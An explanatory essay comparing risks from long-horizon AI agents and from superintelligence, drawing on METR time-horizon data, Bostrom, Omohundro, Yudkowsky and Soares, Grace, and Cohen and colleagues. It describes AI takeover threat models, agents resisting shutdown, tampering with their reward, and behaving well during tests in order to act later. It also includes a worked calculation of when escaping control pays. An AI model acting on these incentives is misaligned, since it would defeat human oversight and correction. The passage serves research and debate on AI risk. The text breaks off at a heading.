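# Long-Horizon Autonomous AI Agents and Superintelligence: Whether Their Risks Differ

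## What a long-horizon agent is and what is in dispute

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions toward a goal, using tools such as a web browser, an email account or a code editor. A long-horizon agent takes on tasks with many dependent steps that would take a skilled person hours, days or longer. Such systems now book travel, buy goods, draft documents and manage schedules with little supervision. Researchers disagree about what makes them dangerous. Some think the danger comes from pursuing goals over long periods, which would mean that systems already on sale pose it. Others think the serious danger begins only with superintelligence, meaning AI far more able than the best humans in nearly every field.

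Agents reached a mass audience in 2026. In October, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with Muse, the company's personal agent, within a month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, 2026). On December 2, OpenAI opened its competing agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026).

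### One booking, handled three ways

Suppose a traveller has to be in Lisbon for a conference and has 900 euros to spend. With a search engine, she types the queries, compares fares and enters her card number herself, and if the airline cancels, she starts again. A chatbot can turn a one-sentence request into a sensible itinerary, but she still has to make every booking. An agent given the same sentence searches the airline and hotel sites, pays with a stored card and monitors the bookings for a week. When the airline drops the connecting flight on Saturday night, the agent buys a seat on another carrier, moves the hotel booking by a night and emails the organisers before the traveller learns of the change the next morning.

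*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) draws a similar comparison between a search engine, which leaves the reader to compile a literature review, and a more agentic system, which compiles the review itself. The paper treats agency as a matter of degree and names four characteristics that increase it, especially in combination.

*Underspecification* is the degree to which a system can reach a goal without being told concretely how. The traveller never said which airline to use or whether a departure at five in the morning was acceptable, so the agent decided both. *Directness of impact* is the degree to which a system's actions affect the world with no human in between. If the chatbot suggests a bad flight, the traveller can notice before she pays, whereas an agent that picks one has already spent the money. *Goal-directedness* is the degree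 to which a system acts as if its makers had designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective, here a trip that fits the dates and costs less than 900 euros. The definition uses "as if" because Chan and colleagues leave consciousness out of it. *Long-term planning* covers decisions that depend on one another over time, such as buying a refundable fare on Monday because the conference programme may change on Thursday. It also covers predictions over a long time horizon, so a system can have some of this characteristic without acting.

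A system can be strong in one characteristic and weak in another. The chatbot handles a good deal of underspecification when it works out an itinerary from a single sentence, but it has almost no direct impact. In *The AI Agent Index*, Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) found no widely accepted definition of "AI agent" and used the same four characteristics to decide which products to include in their catalogue of 67. They also point out that a chatbot often does harm through a person who acts on its output, whereas an agent can do harm directly.

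The traveller is the agent's principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. Chan and colleagues take the term from principal–agent theory, the study of delegation between parties whose information and incentives differ. A human travel agent on commission may prefer the more expensive hotel. Software earns no commission, but training can lead it to aim for a completed booking when the traveller wants a good one. Some critics object that talk of AI agency obscures the role of the people who build and sell these systems. Chan and colleagues agree that responsibility stays with people, much as an employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm. They still use the word "agency" because they reject the assumption that developers fully control what their systems do.

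### How a language-model agent works

Most current agents are built around a language model, a program that takes in text and writes a continuation. The model cannot open a web page or pay a bill by itself, so developers surround it with software called a scaffold. Casper and colleagues describe the scaffold as supporting planning, memory and the use of tools.

For the Lisbon trip, the scaffold sends the model the traveller's request, a list of the available tools and a record of everything done so far. The model writes a proposed action, such as a flight search for certain dates. The scaffold runs the search, adds the results to the record and sends the updated record back. The model then uses the fares to write its next proposed action. The cycle repeats, perhaps hundreds of times, until the model signals that the job is finished or the run hits a limit on time or text.

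A week of rebooking takes more than one such run. The model retains nothing between sessions, so the scaffold stores external notes on the budget, the booking reference and the traveller's dislike of night flights. A timer or an incoming email starts a new session, the scaffold loads the notes, and the loop resumes. Later sessions lack any information the notes omit, which is one of several reasons agents succeed less often at longer tasks.

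Agency belongs more to the assembled system than to the model inside it. A chatbot and an agent may contain the same model and differ only in that the agent can use a payment card. An operator can reduce a system's agency without changing the model, by removing a tool or requiring approval before each payment.

### Capability, generality, agency and autonomy

The word "advanced", as applied to AI, covers at least four properties, though people often use it as if it described a single scale. Capability is how well a system does its tasks, and generality is how many kinds of work it can do. Agency, the combination just described, is how far a system pursues goals, works out the means itself, acts without a human in between and plans ahead. Autonomy is how long and how freely it acts without human approval.

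A chess engine beats every human at chess and can do nothing else, so it has capability without generality. It plans toward a goal, but its moves change only the board. A question-answering model may explain tax law and organic chemistry equally well, which makes it general, but it has little agency because it stops after answering. Chan and colleagues give factory robots as an example of autonomy without agency, because they run for long periods with no operator but stay within the factory and affect only the product they are making. An agent built on a weak model could have agency without much capability if it were free to book and pay for travel but mistakenly booked a trip to Lisbon, Ohio, instead of Lisbon, Portugal.

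The separation is not complete. Chan and colleagues associate autonomy most closely with directness of impact, and an agent that must ask before every payment has less of both.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI about as able as people across most cognitive work. This definition and the definition of superintelligence cover only capability and generality, and neither requires a system to pursue goals or to act in the world for any length of time. A superintelligent system that only answers questions is therefore conceivable, and so is a mediocre agent with full access to a company's bank account. Much of the dispute is about which of these should worry people more, and whether anyone could really build the superintelligent question-answerer.

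### How long a task agents can finish

The usual measure of progress on long tasks comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For tasks without reliable times it falls back on estimates or on times from its own quality checks. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a logistic curve to the results, which in symbols is

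log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b · log t

where p is the agent's chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and a and b are numbers fitted to that agent. At even odds the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is the t for which log t = a/b. For an 80% chance the left side is log 4, which gives a shorter task. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found 80% horizons roughly five times shorter than 50% ones.

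"Half the time" is an average over very different tasks. An agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, the agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The horizon measures the difficulty of a task, though it is also easily mistaken for the length of time an agent can be left alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. The Lisbon agent runs unattended for a week, but a competent assistant might spend two hours in all on the same trip, so METR would call it roughly a two-hour task. The agent has a great deal of autonomy but needs only a modest horizon, and an argument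 about "long-horizon" agents may concern either autonomy or horizon.

The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, according to the 2025 paper. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that GPT-4, released in March 2023, managed tasks of about four minutes, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, managed tasks of about 12 hours. The confidence interval for the 12-hour estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few tasks were left that could set an upper limit. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

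Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, on 20 November. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). According to widely repeated figures from the news outlet The Information, relayed by Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, the length grows about tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the older pace of doubling every seven months. Lee, assuming a doubling every six or seven months, had expected week-long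 tasks in 2027.

These are press figures, and the working week is probably the less reliable of the two. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but the horizons were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour week could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. The 50% horizons of recent models also fell by up to 20% when METR (2026) corrected one modelling mistake. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier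 than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

For an agent that books travel or manages staff, the larger doubt is whether METR tested the right kind of task. METR built its earlier suite from self-contained tasks that a computer can check against clear criteria, and METR (2026) acknowledged that none of them involved going back and forth with a person. The November update included some messier tasks, and the models did poorly on them. When asked to design new AI evaluations, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, as Newsroom America reports.

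Records from inside the AI companies also give shorter task lengths than benchmarks do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. On that work, the task length at which agents succeed half the time is much closer to two hours than to forty. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates the task length at 80% success to be about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google, which is 33 and 41 times shorter than projections from benchmark scores. Part of that gap arises because METR times people who are new to a task, while a specialist who knows the project may be up to ten times faster, by an estimate that Naam cites. Even after a tenfold correction, the projections are three or four times too long.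 Still, OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, so agents are improving at company research as well as on benchmarks.

### The dispute and the five views

A longer horizon lets an agent do more while its principal is away. The disagreement begins with the separate question of whether the agent will do what the principal meant.

Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) collected warnings about superintelligence that several well-known researchers gave in November 2026. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, described a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI development, and she expects that the resulting systems could "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict". The magazine found that even among people who fear such outcomes, most think they are a few years away rather than a few months. In this view,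 the booking agent is a weak precursor of the dangerous systems. The opposing view is that the booking agent already has the dangerous trait, which is pursuing a goal through steps that nobody has approved, and that greater intelligence would only add to the danger.

People in this dispute hold five views. Some think the danger comes from superintelligence, because only a system far more capable than people could defeat their efforts to correct or stop it. Others think it comes from long-term planning toward a goal, which can give a system reason to gather money and access or to avoid shutdown, whatever the goal is. People who study agents in booking, legal, medical and managerial work argue that ordinary agents already do harm there without superhuman ability. A fourth group worries less about any single system than about many agents together, which could displace human decision-making even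 if each did its job acceptably. A fifth group regards agents as ordinary technology, to which people can apply the usual safeguards of testing, liability and limits on access.

Much of the dispute is about facts: whether anyone can build a highly intelligent AI that lacks agency, whether agents keep to a goal over a long task, and what caused the misconduct that testers have already seen.

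## The view that superintelligence is the source of the danger

The argument that superintelligence is the source of the danger is decades older than the agents now on sale. The statistician I. J. Good, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed most of it. Its best-known recent version is in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The version assembled here from all their texts has five premises.

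1. *Intelligence explosion.* Once machines surpass people at designing machines, they can design better ones still, and AI soon becomes far more able than any human.
2. *Orthogonality.* Great intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a more intelligent system need not have better goals.
3. *Instrumental convergence.* Almost any final goal gives a capable agent reasons to stay in operation, keep its goal unchanged and acquire resources.
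4. *Decisive strategic advantage.* An agent far enough ahead of people can act on those reasons and succeed, even against determined opposition.
5. *One try.* Developers cannot reliably give an AI system the goals they intend, and if they get the first superintelligence wrong, they will not be able to correct it.

The conclusion is that the first superintelligent agent, if it comes from methods like today's, will probably take control from people for good.

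### The intelligence explosion

The first premise appears in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), where Good wrote that people could set a good enough machine to designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. He thought this might lead to either utopia or human extermination, so the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, which could do the same. He thought human survival depended on building the first one early, provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

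Good's definition does not require the machine to pursue a goal. A system that produced an improved design on request and then stopped would satisfy it. Good (1962) did briefly consider a motive, remarking that a selfish machine might not wish to design its own replacement.

His argument also doesn't establish how fast ability would grow. Suppose the first doubling takes a year. If each later doubling takes half as long as the last, ability grows without limit within two years (1 + ½ + ¼ + …). If each takes twice as long, ability doubles only four times in the first fifteen years. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that technology has long helped to improve technology without causing explosive growth, so a confident forecast of doom needs evidence that this particular feedback loop is fast.

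MIRI's essay *The Problem* predicts that AI with human-level generality will quickly lead to superintelligence. It cites board games and protein structure prediction, where AI spent little or no time at the level of top professionals. Critics in the discussion of the essay replied that progress had been slower in chess, essay writing and image recognition. According to Grace, chess programs reached amateur level in the 1950s and beat the world champion in 1997. One critic thought that three years with near-human systems, which could work on safety, would make an AI takeover about a third as likely.

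The start of such a loop is no longer hypothetical, since OpenAI's agents already complete nearly half of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks. It is still unclear how fast the loop will run, and a slow intelligence explosion would weaken the argument by giving people more time to respond.

### Which goals a superintelligence would have

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) states the second premise as the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent of almost any intelligence could, in principle, have almost any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake. Bostrom's examples include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and calculating the digits of pi forever.

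The thesis depends on a narrow meaning of intelligence: skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except on any future Tuesday. Parfit considered this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still plan very well around his preference. Similarly, even if moral truths exist and motivate everyone who fully understands them, a system could be superb at planning but lack the faculty needed to understand them. Bostrom allows some exceptions, such as a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long. Stuart Armstrong defends a narrower version in *General Purpose Intelligence*, arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals are physically possible.

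The argument so far concerns what could exist, and Bostrom notes that the thesis does not establish how easy it would be to give a machine a particular goal. To argue that the danger is likely as well as possible, Yudkowsky and Soares turn to how companies make AI. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they compare training to evolution, which favoured humans who found energy-rich food and gave them a taste for sugar. People later used modern technology to satisfy that taste with sucralose, which contains no energy. Training likewise rewards outward behaviour, such as answers that people approve of, and it may leave a system with an inner aim that matches the intended one only under training conditions.

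Grace doubts that the mismatch would be large. Image models learn what faces look like from examples and almost never leave off the nose, so a system that learned human values equally well might come close enough. She raises the best reply herself, which is that a system that understood its situation could imitate the desired values during training while aiming at something else. Its good answers would then be little evidence of its goal. She thinks the mismatch could be very small if developers avoid creating such a system, so the disagreement depends on whether they can.

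### Why different goals lead to the same behaviour

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), Omohundro argued that an AI system with a harmless goal can still cause harm. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture on the paper, is a robot built to play chess. The robot can't win games while it is off, so if it is capable enough, it will act to stop anyone from switching it off. It has a reason to take more computers, because they would improve its play. It will also protect its goal, because it would play less chess if someone changed the goal to checkers. Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives" and says they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them.

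He also argues that self-improving systems will become more consistent in what they pursue. A person who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, burning fuel and ending up no better off by her own standards. A system able to inspect and rewrite itself has a reason to remove such circular preferences. In the limit, it behaves as if it were maximising a utility function, which ranks every outcome on a single scale.

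Bostrom named the general pattern instrumental convergence and listed five goals that would serve almost any final goal: self-preservation, keeping one's goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. Even a modest aim may not limit how many resources an agent uses. An agent told to make exactly 32 paperclips could go on using resources to check that there really were 32, as long as it didn't have to give up anything it cared about. He adds qualifications that popular versions of the argument tend to omit. An agent that can't easily acquire resources may not find them worth the effort, and powerful rivals complicate the reasoning in ways he says nobody fully understands.

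A simple inequality shows how capability enters. Let p be the agent's chance of reaching its goal if it keeps running and q its chance if people switch it off. Let c be the amount by which resisting lowers its chances, for instance because people catch it and dismantle it. Resistance serves the goal only when

p − c > q

For most goals, p is larger than q whether the agent is weak or strong. But c is large for a weak agent, because people will probably notice and win, and close to zero for a strong enough one.

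Most versions of the argument assume an agent, because the premises about goals would not apply to a system that pursued none. People who hold this view attribute the danger to the agent's capability. They think a bad goal is a nuisance in a weak agent but becomes a catastrophe when the agent is strong enough to prevail. People who locate the danger in long-term planning accept much of the same reasoning, including the later theorems about power-seeking, but emphasize p and q.

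### Decisive strategic advantage

An agent with a reason to take control has little to gain from trying if it would fail. Bostrom's 2012 paper describes an agent that becomes the first superintelligence and so gains "a decisive advantage", enough to shape the future according to its preferences. In his 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, he called this a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough to achieve complete world domination.

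In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares try to show how software could gain power in the physical world. According to AI Frontiers' summary, a system could earn or steal money online, pay or blackmail people to act for it, break into the computers that run infrastructure and eventually control robots. A language model with an account on X had already gathered more than $50 million in cryptocurrency, largely through donations from its followers. The book does not predict which strategy would succeed. It compares the situation to playing against the chess engine Stockfish, where an opponent can be sure of losing without knowing which moves Stockfish will use to win.

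The comparison is limited because Stockfish's wins depend on both sides starting with equal pieces under fixed rules, whereas people start out owning the data centres, the banks and the armies. A Lawfare review of the book lists three questions that it leaves open: how hard alignment is, what will happen before the first superhuman system exists, and whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

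### Why today's agents fall below the threshold

Suppose the agent booking the Lisbon trip cared only about making the trip as cheap as possible. More money, more access and staying in operation would all help it, so it might apply for a second credit card in the traveller's name or keep a copy of her email password. But the bank can refuse the application, the traveller can change the password, and the card issuer can refund a fraudulent charge. A legal agent determined to win its case might invent a precedent, but opposing counsel can look it up, the judge can reject the brief, and a higher court can overturn a bad ruling. People can outthink these agents, stop them and repair the damage, so on this view neither can cause a catastrophe, whatever its goal.

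"Outthink" has to mean something broad here. Current models beat experts at some kinds of intellectual work, but being excellent at mathematics would not be enough for an agent to outwit a bank's fraud department, a court and the police together. A superintelligence, by definition, would be better than the people in all of them at nearly everything they do. Omohundro expected such a system to treat every barrier as a problem to solve. If its makers denied it access to its own code, it might build a second system to run the improved version.

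The claim that people can stop today's systems is the weakest part of this view. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that an off switch works well on a known model on known machines, but less well when many copies are running in several organisations, or when a hospital or a payments network has no substitute for the system. An organisation can then have the authority and the technical means to shut the system down but be unable to accept the consequences. These obstacles can arise without superhuman intelligence, but they require wide deployment and dependence, which a single booking agent lacks.

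### Why accidents with agents may be a poor guide

Holders of this view think that experience with these small failures may be a misleading guide to improving safeguards as agents get stronger. *The Problem* describes weaker systems as "passively safe" and holds that many of the problems relevant to superintelligence do not naturally appear in them. Bostrom's example of a machine that calculates digits of pi shows how experience could mislead. The machine cooperates for as long as cooperation yields more digits, and turns against people once it calculates that destroying them would yield more, so its record of cooperation, though genuine, would not help predict what it does later.

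A participant in the discussion of *The Problem* compared developing superintelligence to raising a dragon in a city. The keepers learn a good deal from years of handling a small dragon, but the first real test comes when it is strong enough to burn the city down, whether it took a day or a decade to grow. If two dozen things change between the two stages, careful keepers might see early signs of twelve and anticipate six more. They would still face the other six for the first time when a mistake is fatal.

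A critic in the same exchange accepted that nobody can remove all the risk from such a step, but denied that failure is therefore likely. The critic argued that a machine built in America usually works in Australia because the two places seldom differ in a way that matters to the machine, so anyone predicting failure has to name the difference that will cause it. The critic agreed that one possible difference is serious: a system that works against its overseers will hide a problem for exactly as long as revealing it would get the system corrected.

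*A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* objects that the book assumes a sharp threshold between AI that is too weak to help with safety research and AI that is already too dangerous to use. A commenter replied that even with gradual progress, there is still a gap between failures people can learn from and a failure that kills the people who would have learned from it. These points can both be true. Gradual progress still leaves a last step to a system whose failure would be fatal, but it can make that step much smaller, because each system would be only slightly stronger than one people had already tested.

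The view therefore gives good reason not to treat a clean record with weak agents as proof of safety. Accidents with weak agents are much harder to dismiss, since a safety method that already fails on a booking agent is unlikely to work on a more capable one.

### Does a capable system have to pursue goals single-mindedly?

Grace first objects to the kind of agent the argument assumes. She places goal-directed systems on a spectrum. A thermostat is at one end, a thermostat that also opens the windows is further along, and a system that keeps a room at 68 degrees by buying research, influencing the culture and building a mining empire is at the far end. Only something near the far end has a strong interest in controlling everything. A household robot could tidy up reliably by following a huge number of "if X, then Y" rules, without ever looking for new ways to tidy.

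Buyers may also prefer systems that are less than fully goal-directed. Employers often favour staff who predictably follow rules over staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways. Grace also thinks that inconsistent systems may not make themselves consistent, contrary to what Omohundro expected. A system with circular preferences might change how much it values one item and end up with a new circle.

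Soares gives the strongest answer to this in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting*. He argues that a system must pursue some targets robustly to do well at long tasks, because obstacles keep coming up that no existing rule covers. In *Resources for Chapter 3*, a page on their book's website, he and Yudkowsky explain that by "wanting" they mean only that a system reliably steers toward an outcome and adapts when circumstances change, not that it has feelings.

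Events since 2022 favour Soares on one point, since an agent that finds a new flight after a cancellation does something the rule-following household robot could not. But persisting within a task is very different from building the mining empire. The Lisbon agent can search hard for another flight and have no use for anything once the traveller is home. Grace observes that a player who cares only about winning the timed chess game in front of her should not spend time gathering resources for better chess later. Whether very high ability would bring broader and longer-lasting goals is a separate factual question.

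### Does ability turn into power?

Grace's second objection is to the step from intelligence to control. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in twenty-first-century America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean, because he benefits from what millions of people have discovered, built and shared. Grace therefore argues that we should not expect an AI system somewhat cleverer than a person to outdo a whole society. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the most gifted scientists of the century.

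Intelligence also gives people less of an advantage within a society than the argument seems to require. Grace cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average. Money, legal rights, allies and a reputation for honesty also matter, and people can withhold all of these from machines. If owners collect the income from their AI systems' work, the systems do not get richer by working.

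Yudkowsky and Soares have a reply that relies on many copies of an AI working together rather than on one extraordinary mind. According to AI Frontiers, they think that even AI at the level of a "moderately genius human" would defeat humanity, because it could copy itself almost instantly, think much faster than people and work around the clock, with every copy pursuing the same goal. Grace concedes much of this. Her best guess is that AI systems will be better than people at absorbing shared knowledge and at coordinating, and she agrees that systems with the combined ability of a million human civilisations could probably take over. She also notes an exception to her own rule. If several people can solve mathematics problems of difficulty nine and nobody can solve a ten, the first machine to solve a ten has overtaken the whole of society at once.

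The reply succeeds against the comparison with individual humans, but it changes the premise. The danger now comes from the total amount of machine thinking, how much of it serves the machines' own goals, and how much access people have given it. A superintelligence could create that danger, but so could very many copies of a less capable system.

Grace also applies the whole argument to corporations. Companies pursue goals, those goals differ from humanity's, and a large company can do things no individual can. Yet people do not generally expect companies to wipe them out. A defender can fairly answer that companies consist of people and cannot outthink everyone else, but then the argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, which has the least direct evidence. Grace concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, though she sees no case for calling it overwhelmingly likely.

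### Intelligence as one factor among several

Sienicki and Sienicki make a similar point more systematically. They argue that superhuman performance on intellectual tasks does not by itself establish existential danger, and they write a system's effective power as

P = F(c, a, r, d, k; η)

Here c stands for cognitive capabilities, a for autonomy, r for access to resources and d for the authority people have delegated to the system. The letter k covers coordination and connections with other systems, and η covers the surrounding institutions and controls. The function F is unspecified, so the formula lists factors to consider but cannot produce an estimate.

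They also separate the chance of a catastrophe from the chance that it becomes permanent. If p is the probability of a civilisation-scale catastrophe involving AI, and Q is the probability that humanity then avoids extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent loss of control, the existential risk from such a catastrophe is p(1 − Q). The superintelligence view in effect holds that Q is high when the AI is weaker than people, because people can recover, and close to zero when a stronger system opposes them. Humanity could also lose its influence gradually and permanently without a catastrophe, which is an additional risk not included in p(1 − Q).

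Sienicki and Sienicki give a mixed answer on whether superintelligence is necessary. They say specialised systems could do serious harm through wide deployment, or because many of them share a model and make the same error at once. But they say this does not show that current or moderately capable systems could bring about an existential outcome. Showing that would take a credible account of why every safeguard and every chance of recovery failed.

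Yudkowsky and Soares could accept the formula but deny that its terms are independent. In their account, a sufficiently capable system starts with little money or authority and obtains both by persuasion, trade or theft, so a large enough c eventually increases r and d. If they are right, limits on access only delay a superintelligence. Intelligence alone will not be enough for it to take control, however, if people can keep those limits in place against a much more capable system.

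## The view that long-term planning toward a goal is the source of the danger

Limits on an AI system's money and access matter only if the system has a reason to get around them. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) traces that reason to long-term planning. Michael Cohen is a safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and his co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook. The article defines a long-term planning agent as an algorithm built to prefer whichever plan it expects to best serve a given goal over a long time horizon.

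"Horizon" here means planning horizon, or how far into the future results matter to an agent's choices. This differs from METR's 50% time horizon. An agent might finish a week's programming while aiming only for code that passes its tests, and a much weaker agent might choose every action for its effect ten years later.

### From maximising reward to taking control

The main example is an agent trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts to earn more in future. A company might train an agent to arrange its employees' travel, using their ratings as the reward. If the training works perfectly, the agent chooses whatever it expects to bring the highest total of ratings over the coming years.

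People control that total because a manager can give the agent low ratings, stop collecting ratings or switch the agent off. As long as anyone can withhold reward, the agent can expect less than the maximum, and it would expect more if people lost that power. Cohen and colleagues argue that an advanced agent would therefore have a strong incentive to remove people's control over its reward if it had the opportunity. The argument doesn't require the agent to resent the manager or to value its own existence.

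The agent does have to notice that it could tamper with its reward. Everything the travel agent saw in training fits two explanations, that good trips bring reward or that high numbers in a certain file do. The two can be told apart only once the agent is able to write to the file. An agent that gathers information whenever it is worth the effort would try this, and would find that the numbers in the file bring the reward. After that, the main threat to its reward is that somebody will interrupt it. The agent can never reduce the chance of interruption to zero, but it can always reduce it a little more by using more energy and equipment, which gives it a reason to seek control of the power supply.

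Cohen listed his assumptions in a September 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy. The agent must form hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do and act rationally when it is uncertain. It must not rule out in advance that tampering with its own inputs could benefit it, and such experiments must not have very large downsides. Some course of action open to the agent must also lead to a successful takeover. He added that the argument doesn't predict which agents companies will build. The last assumption excludes today's booking agents, so even on this view an agent needs the ability to take over as well as the motive that comes from its planning horizon.

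One weak point is the assumption that an agent trained with rewards will aim at reward. Alexander Turner, who also proved the best-known theorems about power-seeking, denied this in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022). He argued that rewards strengthen whatever behaviour came before them, and that the resulting system may aim at something else or at nothing in particular. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that fits his point. Researchers rewarded an agent in a video game only for collecting a coin, which in training was always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

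An agent whose goal is to reach the end of a level would have no reason to seek a file of rewards. Bengio and colleagues reply that a system with a deep understanding of computers could come to see its past rewards differently, just as a bear cub trained with fish may grow into an adult that takes the fish. They don't show that training will produce such a system. The wider argument doesn't depend on this, because the agent can't reach the end of the level if someone switches it off, which gives it a reason to avoid shutdown.

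### A worked example

Suppose an agent earns 1 unit of reward for each step it runs, and people have a 1% chance of stopping it after each step. The agent discounts future rewards by a factor g per step, so a reward t steps away counts for gᵗ of its value. With g = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for 35% of its value, and with g = 0.99 it counts for 90%.

If the agent leaves things alone, it has a 0.99ᵗ chance of still running after t steps. Its expected reward is the sum of (0.99g)ᵗ over all future steps, which is

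1 / (1 − 0.99g)

The agent could instead spend five steps making sure that nobody can ever stop it. Those steps earn nothing and carry the usual risk, but from then on it collects 1 per step with no risk at all. That plan is worth

(0.99g)⁵ / (1 − g)

If the attempt succeeds with probability s and failure leaves the agent with nothing, the attempt's expected value is the second value multiplied by s. The last column of the table gives the lowest s at which the attempt is worth making.

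| Discount factor g | Leaving things alone | Ending the risk, if the attempt is sure to work | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.2 | 5.6 | never pays |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 90.4 | 56% |
| 0.999 | 91.0 | 946 | 10% |

The agent in the first two rows has the same abilities and the same job, so the longer planning horizon alone reverses its choice, with the switch at g ≈ 0.964. Ability also matters. At g = 0.99, an agent with a 40% chance of success should not make the attempt. Planning horizon and ability can also substitute for each other, since an agent with g = 0.999 should make an attempt that will probably fail. This is a problem for the idea that people are safe until an AI system can reliably defeat them.

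The result also depends on how often people intervene. If the chance of being stopped is 0.01% per step instead of 1%, an agent with g = 0.99 does better not to make the attempt (99.0 against 95.1), even if the attempt is certain to work. The assumption that an agent loses only its own future reward if it fails also favors the attempt. An agent that also cared about the people it would harm would need a much better reason to try.

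### Why a test may not reveal the danger

To learn whether an agent would escape human control if it could, testers have to give it a chance. A real chance is reckless because the agent may succeed, but a fake one is informative only if the agent believes it is real. Cohen said in the interview that an agent that recognises the test will behave well, because it will see that it has to pass to reach the real world. In his view, even hundreds of papers showing that fake chances work on the best agents of the day would provide no evidence about the first agent that could tell a fake chance from a real one.

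Behaving well during a test in order to misbehave later is itself a long-term plan. An agent whose planning horizon ends with the test gains nothing by waiting. A long horizon thus gives an agent a motive to take control and a motive to hide that aim. Hiding it takes skill, though, and an agent that is careless or misreads the situation can still fail a test, which gives its developers useful information.

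Cohen has proposed a design that keeps the agent's intelligence but shortens its horizon. His "boxed myopic" agent talks with a person in a sealed room and aims only at reward within the current episode. When the person presses the button to leave, the episode ends before the door opens. The agent may understand how its words will affect the outside world, but those effects come too late to change its reward, so it has no reason to try to influence them. If the design works, a very intelligent agent can be safe because its goal does not extend beyond the episode. Such an agent would be less convenient to use, however. Cohen conceded that it could not interact with the economy at high frequency, and an agent that spends a week watching for cancelled flights could not work from inside the room.

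### Three conditions for losing control

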